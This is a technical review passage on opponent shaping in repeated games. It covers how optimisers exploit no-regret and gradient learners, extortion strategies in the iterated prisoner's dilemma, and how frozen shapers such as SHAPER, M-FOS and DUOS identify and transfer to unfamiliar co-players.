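How far above V an optimiser can get depends on the learner's rule. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) calculated the most an optimiser can earn from any no-regret learner in a given game, and constructed a learner that yields that much. In some games this maximum is above V, but no mean-based learner yields more than V. Reaching the maximum may require the learner to keep playing actions that are never sensible, and a mean-based learner drops these once their total payoffs fall behind.

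*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes each learner by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes an optimiser can bring about against it, where an outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. In the example, an even split between Top with Left and Bottom with Right is on the mean-based learner's menu (in the limit where the 0.1 shrinks to zero) but not on a no-swap-regret learner's. All no-swap-regret learners have the same menu, and every other no-regret learner's menu contains it. An optimiser that only makes commitments can therefore expect similar results against all no-regret learners, but one that aims for outcomes outside the shared menu needs to know which learner it faces.

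A learner that cannot be manipulated is not always better off. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call a rule Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well against every optimiser and clearly better against some. Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but multiplicative weights is not in some games. However, they also point to contract problems in which both players earn more when the learner uses a manipulable rule.

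### When the optimiser does not know the learner

A frozen shaper that meets an unfamiliar co-player has less information than these optimisers. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an optimiser that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's, and constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Even if the optimiser knows it is playing one of these two games, some no-regret learner will hold it below V by a fixed amount per round in one of them, whatever it does. Correct advice about the game may not help either. In a proof in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the optimiser has such advice, but the learner acts as if its payoffs were different and punishes anything close to the Stackelberg strategy until the optimiser abandons it.

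Some knowledge of the update rule can be enough to overcome this. If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that was better in the last round, each shift reveals its preference, and the optimiser can search for the strategy at which that preference changes. Zhang and colleagues also treat mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, with known step sizes. In that case, the optimiser can infer the learner's relative payoffs from how far the learner's policy moves. It explores for a small part of the run, then commits to a slightly cautious version of the Stackelberg strategy. If the step size is constant, misjudging it does little harm, because the error rescales all the estimated payoffs equally and leaves the best responses unchanged. A schedule like the one in the example does not tolerate this error, because it depends on when the learner will switch. Meta-training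 on gradient learners may give a shaper similar knowledge of how its co-players update, but only for rules like those it trained on.

The learning rule also affects how long such a search takes. To see how a mean-based learner responds to a new strategy, the optimiser has to play it long enough to outweigh the whole history. Each test must therefore be longer than all earlier tests combined by some constant factor, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of tests. Brown and colleagues give games where finding the Stackelberg strategy takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based learner but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. Their methods eventually work against every learner whose regret stays low throughout the run, whereas Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result concerns learners that need low regret only by the end.

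Gradient learners are hard to classify. Brown and colleagues treat online gradient descent as forgetful and therefore quick to test, while *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) lists it as mean-based. The term "online gradient descent" covers two procedures. One adds up all past gradients and converts the total into probabilities, so old experience keeps its weight. The other adjusts the current probabilities and discards any part of the change that would take them outside the range from 0 to 1, which erases some of the effect of past experience.

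Even with complete information, an optimiser may be unable to compute the best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find near-optimal play against multiplicative weights in general. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of mean-based learners. Its proof uses games whose number of actions grows with T, so it has little bearing on a game as small as the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In larger games, the result is a reason to doubt that a trained specialist comes close to the best possible score.

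### From single moves to whole policies

The theorems do not apply directly to a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, because they concern learners that choose single moves, whereas the naive learner updates a whole conditional policy. Its gradient reflects how cooperating now can change what the other player does next. If the theorems did apply, they would rule out profitable shaping. Defection is the best response to anything in a single round, so V is −2, and because each player has only two moves, no optimiser could average more than that against a no-regret learner. M-FOS, however, averaged −0.51 against a naive learner.

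Ordinary regret does not account for how the co-player would respond to different moves. A player that always cooperates with tit-for-tat has a regret of 1 per round, since defecting against the same sequence of moves would have scored 0 instead of −1. But tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with the reward a fixed policy would have received, given the co-player's responses to that policy.

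One way to adapt the theorems is to treat each episode as a round and each memory-one policy as an action. Deterministic policies alone then give a player 2⁵ = 32 actions, so the protection for learners with two actions no longer applies. V becomes the most a shaper can earn by committing to one policy while the co-player best-responds to it.

For the older IPD payoffs, this V is −0.5. The co-player can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting, so it will not accept less. The shaper does best, while leaving the co-player at −2, when the co-player always cooperates and the shaper cooperates half the time. The shaper can get arbitrarily close to this outcome by opening with defection, always answering defection with defection, and answering cooperation with cooperation slightly more than 52% of the time. For γ = 0.96, 52% is the threshold derived earlier, above which the co-player does better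 by cooperating.

Such a policy is close to an extreme form of the extortion that Press and Dyson discovered. In their strategies, known as zero-determinant, the linear relation between the two payoffs makes the extortioner's surplus over mutual defection χ times the co-player's:

(extortioner's payoff + 2) = χ × (co-player's payoff + 2).

With these payoffs, a player can enforce this by always defecting after the co-player defects and cooperating with probability (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after the co-player cooperates. Setting χ = 1 gives tit-for-tat. With χ = 3, the probability is 5/7. If the co-player then always cooperates, it averages −1.57 and the extortioner averages −0.71, so their surpluses are 0.43 and 1.29.

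M-FOS also scored −0.71 against the co-player that adapts to M-FOS's next policy before playing. Lu and colleagues plotted the payoffs that different co-players could get against the policy M-FOS had learned. The points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would for an extortioner, although M-FOS may have learned a different policy from the one just described. Against a co-player that never lags, the most M-FOS could do was commit to a good policy, and it scored 0.21 below the theoretical limit. It may have fallen short because the co-player gains less from cooperating as the shaper nears the limit, which weakens the co-player's gradient towards cooperation.

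Similar policies emerge against slower learners. Meulemans and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained shapers against naive learners and found that extortion strategies fitted the resulting policies well, unlike random policies. But extortion works only if the co-player gives in. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) point out in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that two extortioners hold each other to zero surplus, which here means a payoff of −2 each.

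### What slow learning adds

Commitment alone cannot explain M-FOS's result against the naive learner. M-FOS's score of −0.51 is just within the limit for a commitment, but the naive learner scored −2.14. It could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, so its regret was at least 0.14 per round. Each gradient step took the naive learner only part of the way towards the best response to a policy that M-FOS might already have changed.

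Training does not always find this additional gain. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm instead of PPO, M-FOS scored −0.745 and the naive learner scored −1.69, which is above the mutual-defection payoff.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe a related effect in zero-sum games. Against a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights, an optimiser can earn more than the value of the game, partly because the learner reacts late to changing play. Over T rounds, the gain from this delay scales with the step size times T. The gain per round therefore fades if the step size shrinks suitably as runs get longer, but persists if the step size is constant. The naive learner's step size is constant, which would help explain how M-FOS could keep winning 0.20 per round at matching pennies.

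The theory therefore suggests that a shaper's gains come from two sources that should transfer differently. The shaper should still gain from extortion against any co-player that eventually best-responds to a fixed policy, however fast that co-player learns. Its gains from anticipating the co-player's updates depend on how fast and in what direction the co-player's policy changes, so they could turn into losses against an unfamiliar learner.

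This is a prediction rather than a theorem, because several assumptions fail even when whole policies count as actions. A gradient learner climbs towards a nearby optimum and may never find its best response, so it can keep defecting against a commitment that should induce cooperation. The theorems also concern long-run averages, whereas the meta-episodes described so far last between 16 and 100 episodes. An example in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the optimiser's average payoff can take very long to fall to V, even against no-swap-regret learners. According to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), an optimiser facing two or more learners may not be able to secure V, so the results are less informative about a shaper that faces a group.

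Protecting a learner is also more complicated in games with several moves in sequence, because swap regret has more than one possible definition there. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) identified a version, profile swap regret, that is low exactly when an opponent cannot manipulate the learner. Their efficient algorithms keep it low, which limits an opponent's total gain above V to the order of √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. None of the co-players that Lu and colleagues used has such a guarantee, so the reported scores do not show how much M-FOS could earn from a learner designed to resist manipulation.

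## How memory lets a shaper identify its co-player

A recurrent network still updates its internal state after its weights are frozen, so the same weights can produce tit-for-tat in one meta-episode and steady defection in another, depending on what the co-player has done. If the state tracks how the co-player's behaviour changes between episodes, it can act as a running estimate of which learner the shaper faces. With a good estimate, the shaper could adjust its timing to a faster or slower learner and keep some of the gains that depend on anticipating the co-player's updates.

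### Telling a fast learner from a slow one

Take a simplified naive learner that cooperates with the same probability p in every round, and whose only parameter is x, the log-odds of cooperating. The shaper plays tit-for-tat. With the older IPD payoffs, a player gets −2 per round, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the learner, so the learner's discounted average per round is

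V = −2 + 2(1 − γ) + (2γ − 1)p.

For γ = 0.96, V rises by 0.92 per unit of p. The gradient with respect to x is 0.92p(1 − p), which is 0.23 when p is 0.5. Suppose the co-player starts at p = 0.5 and the shaper treats step sizes of 1 and 4 as equally likely, both applied to the gradient of the per-round average. After one update, a co-player with step size 1 has log-odds of 0.23 and cooperates 55.7% of the time, while one with step size 4 has log-odds of 0.92 and cooperates 71.5% of the time.

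In the next episode, the shaper sees the co-player cooperate in 14 of 20 rounds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by how much more probable this record is for the fast learner than for the slow one:

(0.715/0.557)¹⁴ × (0.285/0.443)⁶ ≈ 2.3.

Each cooperation multiplies the odds that the co-player is the fast learner by 1.28, and each defection multiplies them by 0.64. The odds go from 1:1 to 2.3:1, a probability of 70%. The same rate of cooperation over 100 rounds would give odds of about 69:1, but a two-round episode could raise them to at most 1.7:1. Evidence accumulates across episodes in the same way, so a shaper that plays short episodes has to remember many of them.

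The estimate matters because the shaper has to treat the two learners differently. Against tit-for-tat, the fast learner passes 90% cooperation after 4 updates and the slow one after 14. If a shaper started to exploit its co-player after 4 updates, a slow learner would be cooperating only 71% of the time.

How much the shaper finds out also depends on how it plays. If it always answered defection with defection and answered cooperation with cooperation 52% of the time, the learner's gradient would be almost exactly zero. Both learners would stay at 50%, and watching them for longer would not help the shaper tell them apart.

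### When neither hypothesis is true

Suppose that the co-player has stopped learning and still cooperates half the time. If it cooperates in 10 of the 20 rounds, the same calculation gives odds of 6.8:1 in favour of the slow learner. For the following episode, the two hypotheses predict cooperation rates of 61% and 84%, so cooperation in 10 of 20 rounds again raises the odds to more than 2,000:1.

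The slow learner describes this co-player poorly, but the odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other, so they can become extreme even if both are wrong. A co-player that was learning to defect would push the odds towards the slow learner even faster.

If the shaper acted on this error, it would keep playing tit-for-tat while it waited for cooperation to rise. Against a co-player that cooperates half the time regardless, it would earn −1.5 per round, when always defecting would earn −1. Adding a third hypothesis, with a step size of zero, would solve this particular problem. A more general safeguard is to check how well the favoured hypothesis fits on its own. By the fifteenth episode, the slow learner should be cooperating 90% of the time, so 10 cooperative moves out of 20 would be almost impossible under that hypothesis.

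### Steering learners whose rule is unknown

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, give a general account of this problem. Their steerer is a mediator that pays the agents extra rewards instead of playing against them. The agents are Markovian, meaning that their next policies depend only on their current policies and the rewards. The mediator has a finite class F of candidate learning rules. It can practise on simulations of every rule in F, but gets only one run with the real agents. Huang and colleagues look for the steering strategy ψ that maximises

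(1/|F|) Σ E[β × G − C], summed over the rules f in F,

where G measures how good the agents' final policies are, C is the total cost of the payments, and β sets the weight on the outcome. The strategy can use the whole history of policies and payments. It does not change after training, just as a frozen shaper's weights do not, so anything it finds out about the real agents has to come from that history.

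The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. For a small class of rules, the mediator can replace the history with a belief state, which consists of the agents' current policies and a posterior probability for each rule. The best strategy based on the belief state is also the best one based on the full history. The mediator computes the posterior as in the example, with |F| hypotheses instead of two.

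In one experiment by Huang and colleagues that closely resembles the example, two agents played Stag Hunt with step sizes that varied randomly around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0. The mediator was not given the mean. The researchers compared a strategy trained for each mean with one that used the belief state. Success means finishing within 0.01 of the best total payoff.

| Strategy | Success, mean 0.7 | Cost, mean 0.7 | Success, mean 1.0 | Cost, mean 1.0 |
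|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Belief state | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The strategy trained for faster learners paid slower ones too little to move them far enough in time. The strategy trained for slower learners worked on both but overpaid the faster ones. The mediator with the belief state came close to the matching specialist's cost in each case, but with slower learners it failed more often than the specialist did.

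The guarantees in this framework depend on realisability, the assumption that the true rule is in F. The co-player that stopped learning in the example above violates it. The mediator must also be able to tell the rules apart. Huang and colleagues call a class identifiable if some strategy lets the mediator pick out the true rule with high probability within a given number of steps, by choosing the rule that makes the observed updates most likely. This is possible if, whatever the current policies, some payment makes every two rules predict clearly different updates. The number of steps needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules and is inversely proportional to ζ, a measure of how different the predictions are, so identifying the rule among many distinct candidates can take fewer steps than telling apart two similar ones.

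In another experiment, some of the ten agents learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, which could earn them more payments in total. Below the threshold, they behaved exactly like ordinary agents, so only large payments could reveal their type. Each agent had one of three possible thresholds, one of them infinite, which gave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidate rules. Huang and colleagues trained a separate strategy to choose informative payments, and it identified the agents' types with nearly 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. An opponent shaper cannot offer payments and must probe with its own moves, which can reduce its return and change what the co-player learns.

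### What a trained network keeps track of

SHAPER's outer training rewards only return, so it encourages the network to record a difference between co-players in its state only if doing so raises return. The network has no explicit list of learning rules or posterior over them. If the training co-players all use the same rule and differ only in their starting policies, training encourages the network to estimate the co-player's current policy, but not its step size. Its response to a new step size then depends on how it generalises, which training did not directly shape.

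Willi (2026), one of SHAPER's creators, describes a similar limit in the doctoral thesis *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*. SHAPER has to approximate the co-player's learning dynamics beforehand, so its designers assume that co-players at test time learn much like those in training. Willi suggests studying the distribution of training co-players to extend shaping to more kinds of learners. Other researchers have trained sequence models on mixed populations to infer the co-player from context.

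### History and context

Formally, Khan and colleagues define history as the shaper's observations, actions and rewards so far in the current episode:

τₑ = (o⁰, a⁰, r⁰, o¹, a¹, r¹, …).

Context is the series of such records over the meta-episode so far:

τ̄ = (τ₀, τ₁, …, τₑ).

A player needs history, the record of play within an episode, to reward or punish recent moves, as tit-for-tat does. The co-player's policy is fixed during an episode, so history can show what that policy is but not directly how it changes. Context includes behaviour from before and after the co-player's updates, so it can reveal a change in step size or hint at what the co-player is trying to maximise.

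By these definitions, the Good Shepherd has one round of history in matrix games and no context, while SHAPER has both history and context, limited by what its recurrent state can store.

M-FOS is harder to classify because it has two versions, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains. One version takes policies as input, but only from a single moment. Since a learner's step size can only be inferred by comparing successive policies, this version cannot tell a fast learner from a slow one. It may not need to, because an M-FOS agent that plays tit-for-tat until the co-player's policy reaches 90% cooperation would wait 4 updates for the fast learner in the example and 14 for the slow one, without estimating a step size.

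The version that reads past play has both history and context, but it is less clear how far back its context goes. According to Khan and colleagues, the original used only the last episode, and they gave their own version all earlier episodes to make the comparison with SHAPER fair. However, the outer network that Lu and colleagues describe for Coin Game is recurrent, so in principle it could also have kept information from earlier episodes.

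The designs performed differently when Khan and colleagues tested frozen shapers against new naive learners in matrix games. The scores below are per round, with the shaper's score listed first.

| Shaper | IPD | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd can still reward and punish its co-player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), because this requires only one round of history. Fixed threats do not work in matching pennies, so a shaper can profit there only by changing its play as the co-player adapts, which the Good Shepherd cannot do.

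### A co-player that stops learning

Khan and colleagues tested context most directly with a co-player that learns for two episodes of the IPD and then keeps its policy fixed for the rest of the meta-episode. Once the co-player stops learning, the shaper's behaviour can no longer change that policy, so the shaper should play the best response to it. SHAPER scored −0.8 per round and its co-player −2.0. Without context, SHAPER scored −1.25 and its co-player −1.75.

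Remembering earlier episodes should help a shaper identify its co-player. With memory of only the current episode, it may be able to detect that the co-player is cooperative, but not whether the co-player is still learning. This matters because defecting against a cooperative co-player risks teaching it to defect only if it is still learning. To distinguish the two cases, the shaper has to detect whether its behaviour in one episode changes the co-player's behaviour in the next.

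Plots of the moves in each round show that SHAPER shifts towards mutual defection with uncooperative co-players and towards defecting alone against cooperative ones. The Good Shepherd does not adjust and keeps playing its shaping strategy after the co-player has stopped.

Judging by the scores, the switch was less complete than it looks in the plots. With these payoffs, the two players' average scores can be used to calculate how often each cooperated. SHAPER cooperated in about 40% of rounds and its co-player in about 80%. Without context, the figures were about 42% and 58%. SHAPER's advantage therefore came almost entirely from its co-player cooperating more, since its own defection rate was only slightly higher. Had SHAPER defected in every round and still scored −0.8, its co-player would have scored −2.6. The co-player's fixed policy may still have answered cooperation with cooperation,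 in which case the best response might include some cooperation. SHAPER may also have used the two learning episodes better.

The result shows transfer only if SHAPER did not train against co-players that stop. Khan and colleagues say that the Good Shepherd had not met such a co-player in training, but they do not say this about SHAPER, with or without context. If SHAPER had trained against them, the comparison would still show that context is useful, but not that a frozen shaper can recognise a kind of co-player it has never met. The comparison with the Good Shepherd would also be uneven, because only SHAPER would have had practice.

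### Short and long episodes

Khan and colleagues also tested memory in matching pennies, with episodes of either 2 or 100 rounds. They compared the full SHAPER with a version whose internal state resets after every episode.

| Episode length | SHAPER | SHAPER with state reset each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Resetting the state after each episode removes context and leaves history. Khan and colleagues describe the experiment this way in their text and training plots, but their results tables label the reset version as SHAPER without history. The description of the procedure is more reliable than the label, because removing history while keeping context would not require a reset between episodes.

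The paper's account of the stopped co-player has similar errors. It reports the benefit of context in matching pennies, although the experiment used the IPD. It also cites a plot as evidence that SHAPER without context fails to adapt, but the plot shows the Good Shepherd. The −1.25 is still evidence about SHAPER without context, but the plot is not.

With two rounds per episode, the reset version sees only one of the co-player's moves before making its last choice. One move is too little to reveal a pattern, so it needs information from earlier episodes. With 100 rounds, it can work out the co-player's current policy early in the episode and exploit it for the rest. Khan and colleagues conclude that history can encode a co-player's learning dynamics in some environments. The scores also fit a simpler explanation. In long games of matching pennies, a shaper may do well by identifying the current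 policy afresh in each episode, without estimating how the co-player learns.

In the IPD, context improved the score against the stopped co-player even though a single episode can contain plenty of evidence about the current policy. The games differ because cooperation in the IPD is worth preserving, so the shaper benefits from information about how the co-player will react to exploitation. Longer episodes can therefore only partly replace context. Longer meta-episodes would provide more context, but they could also put a recurrent network in situations that did not occur in training.

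### Averaging over parallel games

SHAPER's averaging over parallel games also affects how well it can identify a learning rule. Khan and colleagues illustrate the need for averaging with a batch of games that have different reward functions. The co-player's update combines what it learned in all of them, so an observer who saw only one game could easily misread the update.

The earlier example shows how this affects the estimate of step size. A naive learner's update is its step size multiplied by its gradient, so a shaper has to know the gradient to infer the step size. Suppose the gradient over the whole batch was 0.23, but cooperation earned unusually high rewards in the one game the shaper followed, so it estimated the gradient at 0.46. The shaper would then expect 61% cooperation from the slow learner and 86% from the fast one. Seeing 14 cooperations in 20 rounds would now give odds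 of about 4:1 for the slow learner, instead of the earlier 2.3:1 for the fast one.

The averaging step mixes each copy's internal state h with the average h̄ over the batch:

h ← λh̄ + (1 − λ)h.

The network then processes the next observation as usual. The remaining share of h stores information about the game this copy is playing. Averaging can also make the estimate of the co-player's current policy less noisy, since every parallel game provides evidence about the same policy. But averaging doesn't compute the co-player's gradient. The network has to learn to store information whose average is useful.

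The benefit of averaging across parallel games depends on how much the games differ and how much the shaper already remembers. The one clear benefit was faster training for M-FOS in the IPD. Khan and colleagues suggest that co-players' behavior varies less in matching pennies, so a single game is more representative of the batch. The shapers in these experiments had access to every game in the batch. If a co-player also learned from games against other opponents, a shaper could average over all of its own games and still misjudge the co-player's update.

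## The same kind of learner with different settings

A naive learner can differ from the shaper's training partners by starting from an unusual policy, learning faster, estimating its gradient in another way, or learning for longer. It still pursues only its own return, so a shaper trained on naive learners has a good chance of performing well against it. Frozen shapers have mostly done so, with one large exception in matching pennies, but several of the tests were easier than they look.

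### New random starts

Khan and colleagues paired their frozen shapers with freshly initialised naive learners, 20 in the matrix games and 100 in the grid games. The grid-game learners were recurrent networks with random weights, which tend to choose moves almost at random, so they probably behaved much alike in their first episodes. A learner that began close to constant defection would be a harder test. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that in the IPD, the right way to adapt to cooperative peers can be the opposite of what works against defecting ones. The paper treats this as a training problem, because the two kinds of peer move an agent's parameters in opposite directions. A shaper trained only against learners that start out near-random has hardly had to handle this conflict.

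*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extends SHAPER to games with three to five players, and one caption refers to "unseen co-players". Each meta-episode in training has a new set of co-players, all recurrent networks that learn by PPO with the same settings, so only the co-players' random starting weights were unseen.

With one shaper among naive learners, SHAPER produced higher total welfare than LOLA in most games, and it exploited its co-players in every three-player game. Its advantage shrank as the number of players grew, especially in Stag Hunt and a tragedy-of-the-commons game, where cooperation is beneficial only if enough players cooperate. How easily players can reach that threshold also matters. The commons game requires three cooperators with either four or five players, and players who choose at random reach that number 31% of the time with four players but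 50% of the time with five. These results show that several learners are harder to shape than one, but not whether a shaper trained with one co-player could shape four.

### Longer and shorter runs

Khan and colleagues continued some runs until the rewards settled, to see how a naive learner would respond to a shaper if the learner had much more time. This took 5,000 episodes in Coin Game and 1,000 in the grid versions of the matrix games. The shapers had trained on meta-episodes of 500 episodes in the grid games and apparently 600 in Coin Game. The 600 comes from a table of settings that is labelled with another game's name but lists 16-step episodes, which match Coin Game. The scores below are per episode, with the shaper's first.

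| Shaper | Coin Game, standard | Coin Game, extended | IPD in the Matrix, standard | IPD in the Matrix, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 5.21, −4.84 | 22.44, 21.49 | 21.94, 22.40 |
| M-FOS (evolved) | 3.13, 2.27 | 3.12, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 14.69, 24.93 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 5.38, −3.31 | 16.16, 24.35 | 15.43, 25.43 |

With the extra time, all three shapers in IPD in the Matrix lost a little and their co-players each gained about 1 point, as expected if the learners were still finding small improvements. In Coin Game, SHAPER's co-player ended up worse off.

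None of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. The paper reports a mean of 15.49 for M-FOS with a standard deviation of 1.28, but a median of 10.47 for the same game. A mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, so the true standard deviation must be larger. If the published standard deviations are actually standard errors, every change in the table could easily be noise.

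The grid version of matching pennies would have been the most demanding test, because the shaper has to keep anticipating the learner's next change. But the averages for all six agents are identical to two decimal places in the standard and extended results. Separate noisy runs would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the extended column may repeat the standard one. In the other two games, the shaper may have settled into steady behaviour well before the extension began, in which case it only had to continue that behaviour.

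Shorter runs had a larger effect. In the IPD check by Lee and colleagues described earlier, moving SHAPER from 100 episodes of 100 rounds to 50 episodes of 20 rounds lowered its score by 0.96 per round. The estimated transfer gap accounted for 0.30 of that drop, and the rest can be explained without any failure of transfer. If a shaper earns 2 per round during 20 episodes of teaching and 4 per round afterwards, it averages 3.6 per round over 100 episodes but only 3.2 over 50. Shorter episodes also give the shaper less evidence about its co-player, and give a co-player that learns from sampled play a noisier gradient.

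The long-format shaper's generalisation gap was proportionally larger in matching pennies than in the IPD. Lee and colleagues set a pass mark for their short-format shapers halfway between the long-format shaper's scores in the two formats, which was 0.34 for one seat and 0.52 for the other. The long-format shaper did worse in the short format, so it must have scored below these marks there. The short-format shapers scored 0.72 and 0.76, so the gap was at least 0.38 in the first seat and 0.24 in the second. In the first seat, that is more than half of the short-format shaper's score, compared with about a tenth in the IPD.

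### A faster learner

Lee and colleagues' tournament tested frozen shapers against a naive learner whose settings differed from those used in most of their training. Every pair of entrants played 128 meta-episodes for each combination of their trained copies, and each meta-episode had 50 episodes of 20 rounds. SHAPER had three trained copies, and each of the other meta-learned shapers had five. The naive learner took one exact gradient step after each episode. The table gives the IPD results in reward per round, with all step sizes expressed for the per-round average.

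| Frozen shaper | Naive learners in its training | Shaper's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Exact gradient, step size 1 to 10 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | Exact gradient, step size 25, as in the tournament | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER | PPO | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS-H | Exact gradient, step size 25, as in the tournament | 3.13 | 1.83 |
| COALA-PG reconstruction | A pool of ten learners, in much shorter runs | 2.02 | 1.93 |

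M-FOS is the specialist here because it trained on this learner. DUOS did slightly better without having trained on a learner this fast, so its estimated gap is zero or less. A true gap cannot be negative, so M-FOS was not the best possible shaper for this learner. M-FOS-H, a version that uses the moves of the last episode instead of the learner's policy, scored 0.75 less than M-FOS after training on the same learner. DUOS had no access to the learner's policy either. LOLA, which adapts during play, also did worse than DUOS, scoring 2.90 while the learner scored 2.60, even though its assumed step size was exactly right.

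The jump from 10 to 25 was smaller in practice than it looks. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability one half in every situation and plays against tit-for-tat. With the tournament's payoffs, it immediately loses 2 points by cooperating if tit-for-tat cooperates in that round, and 1 point if tit-for-tat defects. Cooperating also makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the next round, which is worth 0.96 × 3.5 = 3.36 points to a learner that cooperates half the time. One gradient step then changes the learner's probability of cooperating roughly as follows.

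| Step size | Cooperation after it last cooperated | Cooperation after it last defected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 10 | 70% | 80% |
| 25 | 88% | 97% |

The fastest learner in DUOS's training would need only about one more update to catch up with the tournament's learner, while the slowest would need many more. The learners in training therefore differed more from each other in behaviour than the fastest of them differed from the tournament's learner. DUOS did not play tit-for-tat from the start, so its actual opponents followed different paths, but the same saturation applies to any learner whose probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

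DUOS's objective also prepared it for shorter runs. Its training runs lasted 100 episodes, but Lee and colleagues averaged its return over four horizons of 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. Each of the first 11 policies counted about 16 times as much as any policy after the fiftieth update. M-FOS also trained on runs of 100 episodes, but with only a mild discount on later ones, so its training put less weight on early returns. This difference may explain DUOS's small lead.

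The same tournament includes a larger change of speed in IMP, where M-FOS met a learner ten times as fast as the one it had trained on. It won 0.19 per round against its training partner and 0.47 against the faster learner. The theory of slow adaptation discussed earlier predicts a change in this direction, since an opponent that can anticipate how a learner will respond to past play gains more when the learner takes large steps. M-FOS had the advantage of reading the learner's policy before every episode. DUOS had to infer the policy from 20 rounds of moves, and it won only 0.19 per round against the same fast learner.

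In both games, the unfamiliar learner was faster than the ones used in training, so the results don't show whether a shaper would start exploiting a slow learner too soon. Testing that would require a step size well below 1 for DUOS, or a tenth of the usual step size for M-FOS in the IPD, and the tournament included neither.

### A different way of computing the gradient

Like the tournament's naive learner, SHAPER's training partners in the matrix games followed the gradient of their own return, but they used PPO and estimated the gradient from sampled rounds, while the naive learner calculated it exactly. SHAPER scored 3.53 against the naive learner in the IPD, more than the 2.97 that short-format SHAPERs averaged against PPO learners of the kind they had trained on. The exact-gradient learner was evidently easier to exploit. SHAPER's higher score does not make its gap negative, however,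 because M-FOS earned 3.88 against the same learner.

Besides using a different optimiser, the naive learner now had to work from a memory-one approximation of SHAPER, as M-FOS did. If SHAPER behaved differently at the start and end of an episode, the learner was responding to an approximation that missed this difference, and some of SHAPER's gain may have come from that.

Results from the other matrix games help show what transferred and what did not. The table compares the two shapers' rewards per round when they play against the exact-gradient learner.

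| Game | SHAPER, trained on PPO learners | M-FOS, trained on exact-gradient learners |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.82 | 3.93 |
| IPD | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Matching pennies | 0.13 | 0.47 |

In Chicken, a shaper can go straight until the learner gives way, and in Stag Hunt it can keep hunting stag until the learner joins in. Either policy should work on any learner that moves towards its best response, and the change of learner lowered SHAPER's score relative to M-FOS by almost nothing in Chicken and by 0.11 in Stag Hunt. In matching pennies, no fixed policy is profitable, and SHAPER's score fell from more than 0.7 against PPO learners to 0.13. That is 0.34 below M-FOS and 0.27 below M-FOS-H, which scored 0.40 and, like SHAPER, lacks access to the learner's policy. The gap to a real specialist might be larger, because both M-FOS versions had trained on a much slower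 learner.

A likely reason is that the two learners size their steps differently. In Khan and colleagues' settings, the PPO learner uses Adam with a learning rate of 1 and takes eight gradient steps per episode. Because Adam rescales its steps, this learner can change its log-odds substantially even when it has little to gain, although PPO's clipping limits the change. The exact-gradient learner moves in proportion to what it can gain and hardly moves when the shaper plays almost at random. A shaper that had learned to anticipate large changes would have seen fewer of them from the exact-gradient learner. No experiment has changed only the optimiser, so this explanation is a guess.

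The weakest entrant was a reconstruction of COALA-PG, the training method from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. In that method, each training opponent has a set probability of being naive, and setting it to 1 is called pure shaping. Lee and colleagues had no released code, so they wrote their own version. It passed a check based on the paper's pure-shaping experiment but did not reproduce the paper's results for a mixed pool of opponents, so they entered an agent trained only against naive learners.

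The agent scored 2.02 against the learner's 1.93, which is almost no exploitation. The learner's optimiser is one possible cause. Another is the length of the runs, since the agent trained on runs of 200 rounds (20 episodes of 10) and the tournament's runs lasted 1,000. The agent was also a recurrent model, and the naive learner worked from only an approximation of it. The reconstruction itself may also be faulty. Testing whether the change of learner mattered would require scoring the same agent against its training partners in the tournament's format.

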